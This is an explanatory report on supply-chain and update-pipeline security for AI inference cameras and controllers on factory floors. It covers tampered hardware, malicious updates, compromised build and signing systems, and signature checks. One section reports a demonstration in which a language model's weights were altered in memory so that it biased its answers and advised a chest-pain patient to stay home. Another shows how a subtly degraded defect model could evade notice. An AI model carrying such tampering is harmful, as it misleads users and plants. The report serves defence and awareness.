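# Security of edge AI devices on factory floors: compromised suppliers, malicious updates and secure update pipelines

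## What a factory edge AI device is and who can change it

Factory edge AI means running trained machine-learning models on cameras, gateways, controllers and industrial computers beside the production line, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. A machine that does this is called an edge inference device. It takes in images or measurements, runs the model on them (a step called inference) and passes the result to nearby equipment. These devices are part of a plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

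Factories put the model on the device mainly for speed. *Edge ML & Inference*, an engineer's online reference page, gives a limit of 500 milliseconds for visual inspection, because the accept-or-reject decision drives the conveyor, and 100 milliseconds for vibration monitoring. Raw vibration data would also overload the network if every bearing in a plant streamed it to the cloud. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, whose guidance on edge AI took effect in July 2026, adds that local devices keep working when the connection fails, and that many are hybrids, which compute locally but rely on a central service for new models. Several companies can therefore keep changing such a device for years after a factory buys it, and an attacker who gains control of one of those companies' deliveries can change it too.

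### Cameras, industrial computers and controllers

The In-Sight 3900 is a smart inspection camera from Cognex, an American machine-vision company. When a part arrives, a sensor on the line sends a pulse, the camera takes a picture, and its inspection program passes or fails the part. Cognex's *In-Sight 3900 Reference Manual* (2025) lists a trigger input, high-speed outputs for signalling other equipment, two Ethernet ports, and support for EtherNet/IP and PROFINET, two protocols that factory controllers use to exchange data. The camera needs no separate PC. It has a Qualcomm processor, according to Vision Systems Design's *Scalable, PC-Free AI Inspection with Cognex In-Sight 3900*.

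Some plants want one computer to serve several cameras. Siemens (2024) launched the Simatic BX-35A for this kind of work. It is a compact fanless machine built around NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a small module with a processor and a graphics chip (GPU). Customers can order it with Siemens's own operating system, a variant of Debian Linux with NVIDIA's AI software already installed. They can then add vision software from another firm, such as MVTec, whose product page *HALCON on Simatic IPC BX-35A* covers this combination. One device may therefore hold code from NVIDIA, Siemens, MVTec and the volunteers who maintain Debian.

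Much smaller models can run on a gateway or on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that drives machines by fixed rules. *Gather Data and analyse Anomalies locally on the “Edge”* (Borissevich, 2025) describes an edge computer from the German manufacturer Phoenix Contact that collects machine data and detects anomalies locally. *Integrating Machine Learning for Predictive Maintenance on Resource-Constrained PLCs* (Mennilli, Mazza and Mura, 2025) tested a neural network on a Finder Opta, a compact PLC, and found the approach promising despite the limited hardware. Beckhoff, another German maker of controllers, lets engineers train a model elsewhere and load the file into the PLC, where it becomes part of the control application. This saves hardware and an interface, but it also means that anyone who replaces the model file changes the program that runs the machine.

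### Where the devices sit in the plant network

Engineers usually draw a plant's network as a stack of levels known as the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other agencies, matches AI uses to each level. Level 0 consists of the sensors and actuators that touch the physical process. Level 1 contains the PLCs, some of which already run small models that spot anomalies or help maintain a safe state. Level 2 covers the operator screens and supervisory systems for one line or process. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where most large language models are.

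A smart camera fits this drawing badly. It is a sensor, which suggests level 0, but it computes a decision that a PLC at level 1 acts on, and its model may come from a cloud service outside the plant. An industrial computer like the BX-35A would most naturally sit at level 2, and a gateway at level 2 or 3, though plants differ. Updates travel down the stack to all of these devices. CISA and its partners encourage plants to push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system persistent access into it, but new models still have to be sent in.

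### The layers of one device, and who can write to each

Besides the chip maker and the device maker, the integrator and the model supplier also matter. The integrator is the firm that assembles bought equipment into a working line. The model supplier trains the model, and may be the device maker, a specialist firm or the plant's own staff. The table shows the usual division of authority, though contracts and products vary.

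| Layer | What it does | Who can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Runs all other layers; holds the first start-up code | Chip maker during manufacture; device maker once, through one-way fuses |
| Boot firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Chip maker for the earliest stage, device maker for later ones |
| Operating system | Manages programs, files, accounts and network connections | Device maker; on open industrial computers also the integrator and plant engineer |
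| Inference runtime | Loads the model file and executes it on the processor or GPU | Chip maker or a software firm writes it; device maker or integrator installs it |
| Model file | Turns an image or measurement into a score | Model supplier or plant engineer, often through a fleet manager |
| Thresholds and settings | Turn the score into pass or fail and direct the result to other machines | Integrator and plant engineer |

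Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and operates its hardware, and on a Jetson Orin more than one company controls it. The chip's built-in code first loads a stage called MB1. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*, NVIDIA owns this stage and signs it with its own key, and a device maker can adjust it only through a configuration table. The device maker creates a key for its own part of the firmware and burns a fingerprint of that key into fuses, which NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes as bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

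At higher levels, the authority to change a device depends on passwords. Cognex's *User Roles and Access Levels* sets out four levels of access to an In-Sight camera. Only users with Full access can update the firmware or manage other users. Elevated users can change the network settings, manage files and rewrite the "job", Cognex's name for the inspection program. Protected users can operate the camera but cannot save jobs, and Locked users can only look at results. Each camera keeps its own list of users, according to Cognex's *User Settings*. In a plant with 200 cameras, removing an engineer who has left means editing up to 200 lists, which makes it tempting to use one shared password for all the cameras.

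Changing the settings in the bottom row of the table can be as harmful as changing the model, even though they look the least technical. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises the threshold of a safety alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. On an inspection camera, an attacker could similarly raise the score at which a scratch counts as a defect, without altering the model, the runtime or the firmware.

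### How a model gets from training to the camera

Suppose a plant wants a model that finds scratches on metal housings. Its engineers collect pictures of good and scratched housings, label them, and train the model on a central system. One such system is Cognex's OneVision, which went on general release in May after more than 100 customers had used the trial version (Cognex, 2026). Training produces the model's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output for any picture.

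An engineer must convert those weights before a camera can use them. This typically means exporting the model to a common format such as ONNX, then using another tool, usually TensorRT for NVIDIA hardware, to adapt it to the particular chip. Conversion also involves compression, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits but introduces small rounding errors. A model with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 25 megabytes at 8 bits.

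The supplier then gives the model a version number and packages it with a manifest, a signed list of the update's files, their hashes, its version and the devices it is for. The package goes to a fleet manager, the server from which a plant or supplier installs software and models on many devices. When the package reaches a device, *Edge ML & Inference* recommends checking the signature, running the new model on a stored test input, comparing the output with the expected result, and then swapping the files in a single step while keeping the old model so it can be restored quickly. It also recommends tracking model and firmware versions separately, so that either can be updated without waiting for the other.

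Conversion and compression change the model file so much that nobody can match the version on the camera, byte for byte, against the version the data scientists trained. A signature on the trained model is not valid for the converted file, so someone has to sign again at the end. Any computer that handled the model between the two signatures could have altered it.

The fleet manager matters because of its reach. Brian Benoit, a product director at Cognex, said in Vision Systems Design's *Cognex’s Brian Benoit Answers Our Questions about the In-Sight 6900 Vision Controller* (2026) that once a team has validated a model, any authorised user can deploy it across lines, plants or regions. This is the selling point for a company with many factories, but a thief with one such user's login would have the same reach.

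### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and even the smallest change to the file produces a very different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

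A hash alone does not show who approved a file, because a forger can also hash a forged file. To prove its approval, the supplier needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A digital signature is a value the supplier makes with the private key. Anyone with the public key can use the signature to check who approved the file and that the file is unchanged.

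RSA, one of the standard methods, works even with toy numbers. Let the supplier's public key be the pair (33, 3), let its private key be 7, and let the hash of the new model file be 4. The supplier raises the hash to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

The signature is 16. The camera receives the file and the signature, and it already has the public key. It hashes the file and gets 4. Then it raises the signature to the power of 3:

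16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33.

The two values agree, so the camera accepts the file. If someone had altered the file in transit and its hash were 5, the check would fail, because the signature would still give 4. The forger would need the signature for 5, which is 14, and calculating it requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. NVIDIA gives instructions for RSA keys of 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits, and there is no known way to factor a number that large on existing computers.

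A certificate shows whose key (33, 3) is. It is a small file stating that a public key belongs to a particular supplier until a given date, signed by a party whose public key the device already holds. Certificates can form a chain, with each one used to verify the next key, but the chain has to start from a key, or a fingerprint of one, that somebody placed in the device beforehand.

### A plant with 200 cameras

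An imaginary plant makes the stakes easier to count. It has 200 inspection cameras, and each one examines 10,000 parts a day, of which 0.5% are defective. The model catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 0.2% of the good ones. For one camera on one day this gives:

- defective parts: 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, leaving 9,950 good ones
- defects caught: 50 × 0.98 = 49, so 1 defective part gets through
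- good parts rejected: 9,950 × 0.002 = 19.9, or about 20
- total rejects: 49 + 19.9 = 68.9, or about 69

Across the plant, the cameras examine 2 million parts a day, reject about 13,800 and miss 200 defective ones. More than a quarter of the rejected parts are good, so the staff who empty the reject bins will not be suspicious when they see a good part there.

An attacker might want to stop the line, perhaps to demand a ransom. They could do this with firmware that prevents the cameras from starting, or with a model that rejects 20% of good parts instead of 0.2%, which would throw out 1,990 good parts per camera per day.

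An attacker who wants the cameras to pass defective parts has to be more careful. A model that accepted everything would cut a camera's daily rejects from 69 to zero, and someone would notice within hours. If the model instead caught 88% of defects rather than 98%, each camera would miss 6 defective parts a day instead of 1, but its rejects would fall only from 69 to 64. Chance alone moves that count by about 8 on a typical day (the square root of 69), so nobody watching a single camera would notice. With all 200 cameras affected, the plant would ship 1,200 defective parts a day instead of 200. Total rejects would fall by 1,000, far more than chance explains, so anyone who added up the figures could spot the change if the true defect rate had held steady. An attacker could also be more selective. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, warn of subtle degradations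 that take effect only under specific conditions.

Other attackers would want the plant to run normally while they copy data. *Cognex and Cisco Accelerating AI-Driven Machine Visioning* (Jethra and Didier, 2026) acknowledges that inspection images can expose unreleased products and proprietary processes. Cognex states that production images stay local once a model is running, but central training still needs a supply of them. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic are also valuable targets, according to CISA and its partners, because they keep their value for years and help attackers plan a later attack.

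An attacker may also use the camera only to reach other machines. The camera has a legitimate connection to a PLC, and Jethra and Didier advise putting cameras and image-processing computers on the same dedicated network segment, with controls on traffic in and out. This makes sense for speed, but an intruder on one camera is then already on the same segment as all those machines. How far the intruder gets from there depends on the limits the plant has set.

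### Vulnerable products, compromised suppliers and malicious suppliers

A device can become dangerous through a supplier in three different ways, which people often confuse. The first is a vulnerable product, which has a flaw its maker did not intend. Cognex's *Configuring Users*, a help page for an older version of its camera software, lists a preconfigured administrator account with full access and an empty password. An attacker has to reach the device and use the flaw, and the owner can usually fix it by installing an update or changing a setting.

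A compromised supplier is an honest supplier whose products, build systems, keys or update servers an attacker uses to reach its customers. The supplier may not know about the attack. The harmful file arrives as a malicious update, meaning firmware, software, a model or settings made to harm the recipient. Following the usual advice to install updates promptly then helps the attacker. Oesch and colleagues also treat this case separately, because their main scenario assumes a trustworthy release process and a backdoor that arrives through the official channel breaks that assumption.

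Real cases can fall between these two. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras of the security company Verkada. Oesch and colleagues blame basic failings such as weak passwords and poor network controls, which would fit a vulnerable product. But the hackers also obtained customers' physical addresses and WiFi credentials, and the scale of the breach suggests that they got into the company's own systems rather than attacking cameras one at a time.

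A malicious supplier intends the harm. It may have planned it from the start, or an owner, an employee with enough authority or a government may have pushed it to act. CISA and its partners note that businesses based in foreign countries may have to follow directions from their governments that conflict with a customer's interests. From the factory floor, a malicious supplier and a compromised one can look identical, because the same file comes from the same server with the same valid signature. Once the harm is discovered, a compromised supplier has every reason to revoke its keys, name the affected versions and help its customers clean up, whereas a malicious supplier's customers have to do all of that without its help, on devices it may still be able to change.

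## Devices that arrive with tampered hardware or firmware

Someone could alter a camera's chip, solder on an extra part or replace its firmware at any point between design and delivery to the plant. Investigators have documented such tampering in cryptocurrency wallets, cheap media players and network switches, and have reported undisclosed radios and remote-access services in power equipment and robots. None of these cases is a proven attack on a factory inference device, but they are relevant because factory devices contain similar parts and pass through similar supply chains.

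### From chip design to resale

An attacker who tampers with devices early in their life can reach more units but needs better access. Later, an attacker needs little more than a screwdriver and unsupervised time with the device.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Devices reached | What inspection could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The designer's tools, a circuit block bought from another firm, or the chip factory | Possibly every chip of that design | Very little; the chip can pass all normal tests |
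| Board assembly | The design files, or staff at an assembly subcontractor | A batch or a whole product line | An extra or swapped part, by X-ray or comparison with a known good board |
| Firmware loading | The master copy or the programming station | Every unit programmed there | A mismatch with the maker's hash, if someone reads the memory directly |
| Distribution | Possession of each box for long enough to open it | One to several hundred | Added parts, usually only after opening the device |
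| Repair | The workbench or the spare parts | The few devices that come in | Changes from photographs and hashes taken before the repair |
| Resale | Ownership of the used unit | Whatever the reseller ships | Wrong serial numbers, failed authenticity checks, leftover accounts |

Changes inside a chip are the hardest to see. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues designed a weakened random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The wiring stayed the same, so an inspector comparing the chip with its design under a microscope would see nothing wrong. This was a research design, and an attacker would need help inside a chip factory to make such a change.

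Preloaded malicious firmware is much better documented. In December 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security cut off communication between criminals and up to 30,000 picture frames and media players in the country. The malware, called BadBox, was already on the devices when people bought them.

Repair work gives an attacker access to only a few devices, but it also provides a legitimate reason to open them. In *Shattered Trust* (2017), Omer Shwartz and colleagues hid a malicious chip in a replacement phone touchscreen and used it to imitate the owner's touches. The phone's software accepted whatever the screen sent, much as an inspection camera's software accepts whatever its image sensor sends.

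Second-hand and discounted equipment can be counterfeit. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, counterfeiters in China had altered older products to pass as newer, more expensive ones, sometimes adding parts that defeated Cisco's authenticity checks. The motive was profit, but the equipment ended up in hospitals and the US military, and a spy could have used the same route to plant tampered devices there.

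A genuine used machine can also arrive with malicious code installed under its previous owner. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, found that malicious code in a server's management controller could remain when a cloud provider passed the server to another customer. This controller is a small processor for remote administration, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious code from it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and nine working exploits. Smart cameras rarely have a management controller, but the servers that train models and run the fleet manager often do.

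How much a plant learns from opening a few devices depends on how many the attacker reached. Suppose 200 new cameras arrive and a technician, who would recognise an added part, opens 10 at random. If all 200 have the part, the first camera reveals it. If only 10 have it, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191) = 0.41

If only one of 200 cameras has been tampered with, inspecting 10 at random has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against somebody who intercepted one box, but a reasonable one against tampering at the assembly plant. Opening a sealed camera may also void its warranty and ruin its protection against dust.

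### The disputed Supermicro chips

The most famous allegation of tampering during board assembly remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, which claimed that Chinese operatives had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to server boards from the American company Supermicro. The article cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

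Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all issued detailed denials of Bloomberg's story about malicious chips on Supermicro boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test its boards, which found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also denied. No one has publicly produced one of the chips. Such an attack is technically possible, but a plant should not treat the Supermicro story as evidence that one has happened.

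### The radio implants in Ledger wallets

Much stronger evidence of a hardware attack emerged in October 2026. On 9 October, thieves emptied the cryptocurrency accounts of people who had bought hardware wallets made by the French company Ledger. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds an account's secret keys. During set-up it displays a 24-word recovery phrase, and anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the wallet and take the money. *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 13 October Ledger confirmed the cause was implants in wallets sold by CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia. The implants read the phrase from the screen and transmitted it over the mobile network.

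The hardware hacker Joe Grand had already taken apart earlier implants of this type and warned Ledger in March. In *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, Grand (2026) shows how they worked. The attackers fitted a smaller battery to make room and bypassed part of the battery gauge so that it always read full. They added a microcontroller with 32 kilobytes of storage, a mobile modem and an embedded SIM. The microcontroller monitored the wires between the wallet's security chip and its screen, compared the signals with stored shapes of the letters a to z, and passed the text it recognised to the modem.

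Buyers had little chance of noticing the tampering. *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, said his tampered wallet came in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity test. According to Ledger's *Threat Model*, each wallet generates a private key during manufacturing that never leaves the device, and Ledger signs the matching public key. To test the wallet later, Ledger's server sends it a challenge, the wallet signs the challenge, and the server checks both signatures. This proves that the security chip is genuine, as it was in the tampered wallets.

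Ledger's authenticity test can detect a wallet with a fake security chip. Crypto.news reported that a counterfeit from a Chinese marketplace, with added WiFi and Bluetooth parts, failed the test. But in an older experiment, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken altered the firmware on a wallet's secondary processor, and Ledger's software still identified the device as genuine. A factory that checks only the identity of a camera's main processor would likewise miss tampering with other parts on the board.

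Bitquery, a blockchain-data company, first estimated the theft at more than $93 million and later at about $102 million from some 315 accounts. Ledger had not confirmed any total by 13 October. It is unclear where the attackers got the wallets. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, describes a German buyer who reported implants in two wallets from the electronics chain MediaMarkt. Ledger suggested that resellers had bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned goods. The buyer suspected Ledger's own supply chain, because a shop employee had told him that returns go back to the manufacturer. Grand, whose earlier samples came from unauthorised sellers, had advised people to buy from Ledger or an authorised reseller, but CryptoBilis and MediaMarkt were both authorised.

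The same method would be less useful for spying through an inspection camera. A recovery phrase takes up less than 250 bytes, but a camera that takes 10,000 pictures a day at 5 megabytes each produces 50 gigabytes, so a hidden modem would have to select or compress what it sent. Sabotage would take far less data, since an implant wired to the camera's output could hold the signal at "pass" after a one-word command. In either case, the implant's traffic would bypass the plant's firewall because it would use its own mobile connection. A radio survey of the building might detect the implant, but only while it was transmitting.

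### Undisclosed radios and remote access

Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. The experts had also found cellular radios in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers, and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy said that such functions may not reflect malicious intent. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of national security. The report gives good reason to check equipment for undocumented radios, but it does not show that anyone used these radios to attack the grid.

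The Unitree Go1 is a Chinese robot dog, and some versions carry the same family of NVIDIA Jetson computers that factories use for inference. In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that its software started a remote-access service called CloudSail whenever the robot had an internet connection. Unitree had not told buyers about it. Anyone with the right access key could list the connected robots, watch through their cameras and log in using a default password. The researchers counted 1,919 robots that had used the service.

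Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third-party service, that it had since shut the service down, and that it had already stopped making the Go1. The researchers had proved that the access existed and worked, but not that Unitree used it to spy on anyone.

### When to call it a backdoor

People often use "backdoor" for all of these cases, although the word implies that someone built a hidden entrance on purpose. A strict definition would require that the entrance bypasses the owner's controls, that the owner does not know about it, and that somebody intended it to be secret. Examining the device can establish the first two conditions, but proving intent usually requires documents or testimony from the people who built it.

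The Ledger implants clearly meet the definition, because someone must have added the modem and letter-recognition program deliberately. CloudSail bypassed the owner's controls without the owner's knowledge, but an engineer could have installed it for customer support and never mentioned it. "Undisclosed remote access" describes CloudSail accurately without guessing at the motive.

Forgotten debugging features are harder to classify. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip used in more than a billion devices. It had found 29 undocumented commands that could read and change the chip's memory. Espressif, which makes the chip, explained that these were debugging commands and that nobody could trigger them by radio. Tarlogic then changed its wording to "hidden feature". An exposed debug connector on a camera's circuit board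 similarly gives full control, but only to someone with physical access to the camera.

Experts can examine the same device and disagree about whether a flaw is deliberate. In January 2025 CISA warned of a backdoor in the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese patient monitor that sent patient data to a fixed internet address and could fetch and run files from it. The security company Claroty examined the monitor and concluded that the flaw was careless design, partly because the manual told hospitals to use that address on their own networks. Hospitals have to block the address either way, but the motive matters more when they decide whether to buy from the company again.

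### Changing a model after the device has loaded it

Signatures and hashes protect a model while it is stored as a file, but the usual checks no longer apply once a device copies the model's weights into memory to run it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of how an attacker could exploit this gap.

The researchers ran two tests on language models on an NVIDIA platform, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). In one, they remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice.

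The attacker must already have deep access to the machine, through what Eclypsium calls "a sufficiently privileged component" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). That could be the operating system's kernel (its core), a driver, the firmware or a device with direct access to memory. The host computer is the easiest target, according to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026). The demonstrations therefore show what an intruder can do after breaking in, or what a supplier could do with firmware it had already installed.

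NVIDIA responded that the industry knew about these scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. The protection can keep a malicious network card away from the model's memory, but it is less effective against a compromised kernel, because the kernel normally configures it. On a Jetson module, the main processor and the GPU also share physical memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can reach the weights in few steps.

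An attacker may need to change very little. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, cites University of Toronto researchers who reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in GPU memory. The way computers store numbers explains how this is possible. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five bits for its exponent, the power of two that sets its size. For a weight of 0.5:

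- stored exponent: 01110, or 14; the processor subtracts 15, which gives 2⁻¹ = 0.5
- after flipping the first bit: 11110, or 30; the processor subtracts 15, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768

One weight that large can outweigh all the others. Flipping one bit in an 8-bit integer changes its value by at most 128 of its 256 steps, so one flip would usually do less damage to a compressed camera model.

A drop in accuracy that large would reveal the attack, and a subtler one would require carefully chosen weights. Changing the weights in memory leaves the model file intact, so an engineer who checked the file's hash would find nothing wrong. Restarting the camera would load clean weights, unless malicious firmware repeated the change each time.

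### AI makes firmware cheaper to alter

Attackers usually have only the firmware's machine code, without documentation. A specialist has to work out which instructions read the sensor, which handle updates and which can be changed without breaking the device. This work has protected obscure products, because a camera used in a few dozen factories was seldom worth weeks of effort.

AI is removing much of that protection. Chaz Schlarp, a security engineer at Amazon, modified the firmware of a webcam, a microphone and other computer accessories from Asus, Insta360 and Elgato in hours, using Anthropic's Claude Opus for most of the work, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*. Schlarp wanted better control over his own equipment, but said in August 2026 that the ease of it scared him.

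Computer accessories are easier targets than a well-protected industrial camera. If a device accepts only signed firmware, an attacker who understands the code perfectly still needs the supplier's private key or a flaw in the signature check. AI doesn't give an attacker physical access to a shipment either, but it makes uncommon devices that accept unsigned firmware more worthwhile to attack, and many factories have old devices of this kind. Plants can use the same AI tools defensively, for example to list every internet address in a camera's firmware before connecting it.

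### Excluding suppliers by country of origin

Because inspection finds so little, some governments restrict equipment according to where its supplier is based. The strongest argument for this is that a supplier's government can legally pressure it to cooperate. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so even an honest Chinese camera maker could have no safe way to refuse an order.

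Supporters add that a clean inspection does not show that later firmware will be safe. A supplier with remote access does not need to hide anything in the hardware. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The motive appears to have been commercial, but a government could use the same access.

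Opponents point out that a device rarely comes from a single country. An American camera may contain a processor made in Taiwan, a Chinese radio module and software written by volunteers in 20 countries. The nationality on the label can also mislead buyers. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and had rigged its products for decades. Buyers in more than 100 countries had trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

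An origin rule also offers no protection when criminals hack an honest supplier in a friendly country, and it can be expensive. The Federal Communications Commission estimated that the US programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from mostly small telephone networks needed $4.98 billion. If replacing, installing and revalidating one inspection camera cost $5,000, the plant with 200 cameras would pay $1 million, plus the cost of lost production. The same money might buy separate networks and better monitoring for every device in the building, whatever its origin.

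Existing measures cover factory equipment unevenly. Section 889 of a 2018 US defence law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from five Chinese companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, and from contracting with firms that use it. The law refers to video equipment for security and surveillance purposes, but Hikvision's subsidiary Hikrobot sells cameras for factory inspection, so a manufacturer with federal contracts may need a lawyer to determine whether the ban applies to them. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to stop approving new devices that contain radio modules from companies on its security list, which would affect industrial gateways as well as phones.

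The European Commission proposed a broader system in January 2026 that would allow the EU to restrict high-risk suppliers across 18 critical sectors, including parts of manufacturing. In 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and in 2025 it summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied.

The case for excluding a supplier is strongest where it keeps a permanent connection to equipment that can cause physical damage, and weak for a simple part with no network access and no software to update. Lithuania's approach reflects this difference. Its parliament voted in November 2024 to block Chinese companies' remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts, while letting owners keep the equipment.

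## Hijacked build systems, update servers and fleet managers

A camera that arrives without malware can still be compromised by its next update. If an attacker gets a malicious file into a supplier's normal update process, customers' devices download and install it themselves, so the attacker does not have to break into each customer's network.

### From source code to camera

An update starts as source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A build system, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), turns the code into a finished program or converts a trained model for the device. A signing service adds the supplier's digital signature, and a distribution server offers the update for download. At the plant, the fleet manager sends the update to the cameras. A technician can also load it from a laptop through the camera's maintenance protocol,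 the commands its maker provides for servicing.

| Place of attack | What the attacker can change | Would the update carry a valid signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Build system | The files before the supplier signs them | Yes, because the supplier signs the harmful file itself |
| Signing service | Which files receive a signature | Yes, on any file the attacker submits |
| Distribution server | The finished files, or the instructions telling devices what to download | No, unless the attacker offers an old version that the supplier really did sign |
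| Fleet manager or maintenance protocol | What the plant's devices install, and their settings | Not on altered supplier firmware; yes on a model if the plant's signing key is on the same server; settings often have no signature at all |

Attacks on the build system can compromise even customers who check every signature. The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had been inserting a backdoor into its Orion product during the build. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it.

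### The poisoned cache at Ultralytics

In December 2024 an attacker compromised the builds of Ultralytics, a Python library for training and running YOLO models, which are widely used to find objects in images. An engineer could use it to train the scratch detector for the plant with 200 cameras. *Supply-chain attack analysis*, published by PyPI, the registry from which most Python users download packages, lists four bad versions: 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. They installed a cryptocurrency miner on the user's computer.

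Ultralytics built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build steps automatically. To save time, a build can store files in a cache for later builds to reuse. The attacker exploited an insecure automated process to put altered files in that cache. The official build of version 8.3.41 then fetched those files and packed malware into the release. The malicious code was not in the source repository, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the source. The maintainers released 8.3.42 to replace it, but the new version contained the same malware because they had not yet found the cause.

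Both versions had valid provenance records, which PyPI calls attestations. These are signed statements of which repository and build process produced a package. The attestations were accurate, because Ultralytics's official process had built the packages from Ultralytics's repository, but they did not cover the contents of the cache. Investigators could still tell from them that the malware had come through the official build and not through a stolen upload password, so they only had to search the source code and the build itself.

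The attacker published Ultralytics versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old upload token, a kind of password for automated tools. The project had probably stopped needing the token but had never revoked it. Neither version had attestations or matching activity in the repository. An installer that required attestations from Ultralytics could have refused both versions, but installers did not yet check for them.

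Package registries have since concentrated on old tokens. PyPI planned to look for tokens that projects no longer used and was developing a quarantine for suspicious releases. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, made bigger changes after a self-spreading worm used stolen tokens to infect hundreds of its packages in September 2025. By the end of that year it had cancelled its older tokens, which never expired, and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. Such changes make an attack like the one behind 8.3.45 harder, but they would not have stopped 8.3.41, which came through the official build. For that problem, PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when building a release.

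A more patient attacker could have used the same access to alter the weights of every model an engineer trained. The plant itself would then have converted, signed and installed the altered scratch detector, and all 200 cameras would have accepted it. PyPI also recommends fixing the exact version and hash of each library. This would have kept 8.3.41 off a training computer set to use 8.3.40, until someone decided to upgrade.

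### Intruders on a signing server

In June 2025 a software developer noticed attempts to connect to its administrators' computers from accounts that had no reason to make them. It called in Kaspersky, a Russian security company, whose industrial team, ICS CERT, described the case in *Supply chain attack* (2026). The intruders were BO Team, a pro-Ukrainian group known for attacking Russian organisations, so the developer was most likely Russian.

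The attackers logged in to an internet-facing Linux server using a service account with a password. From there they took over nearly all of the company's systems, including its mail, network equipment, backups, security tools and DNS zone, which holds the records that direct visitors to its servers. They also compromised the build system and the server that signed the company's software.

BO Team usually steals data, disables the victim's computers with ransomware and boasts about it on Telegram. This time it planted backdoors, did no damage and kept quiet. Kaspersky ICS CERT concluded that the group probably planned to attack the developer's customers, and that the developer had apparently stopped it in time. Nobody has confirmed a malicious release.

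Checking signatures would have done little to protect the customers, because a file signed by the real signing server would have passed. Control of the DNS zone could have helped the intruders direct customers to that file. Many companies keep the private key in hardware that stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder who controls the signing server can still use that hardware to sign files.

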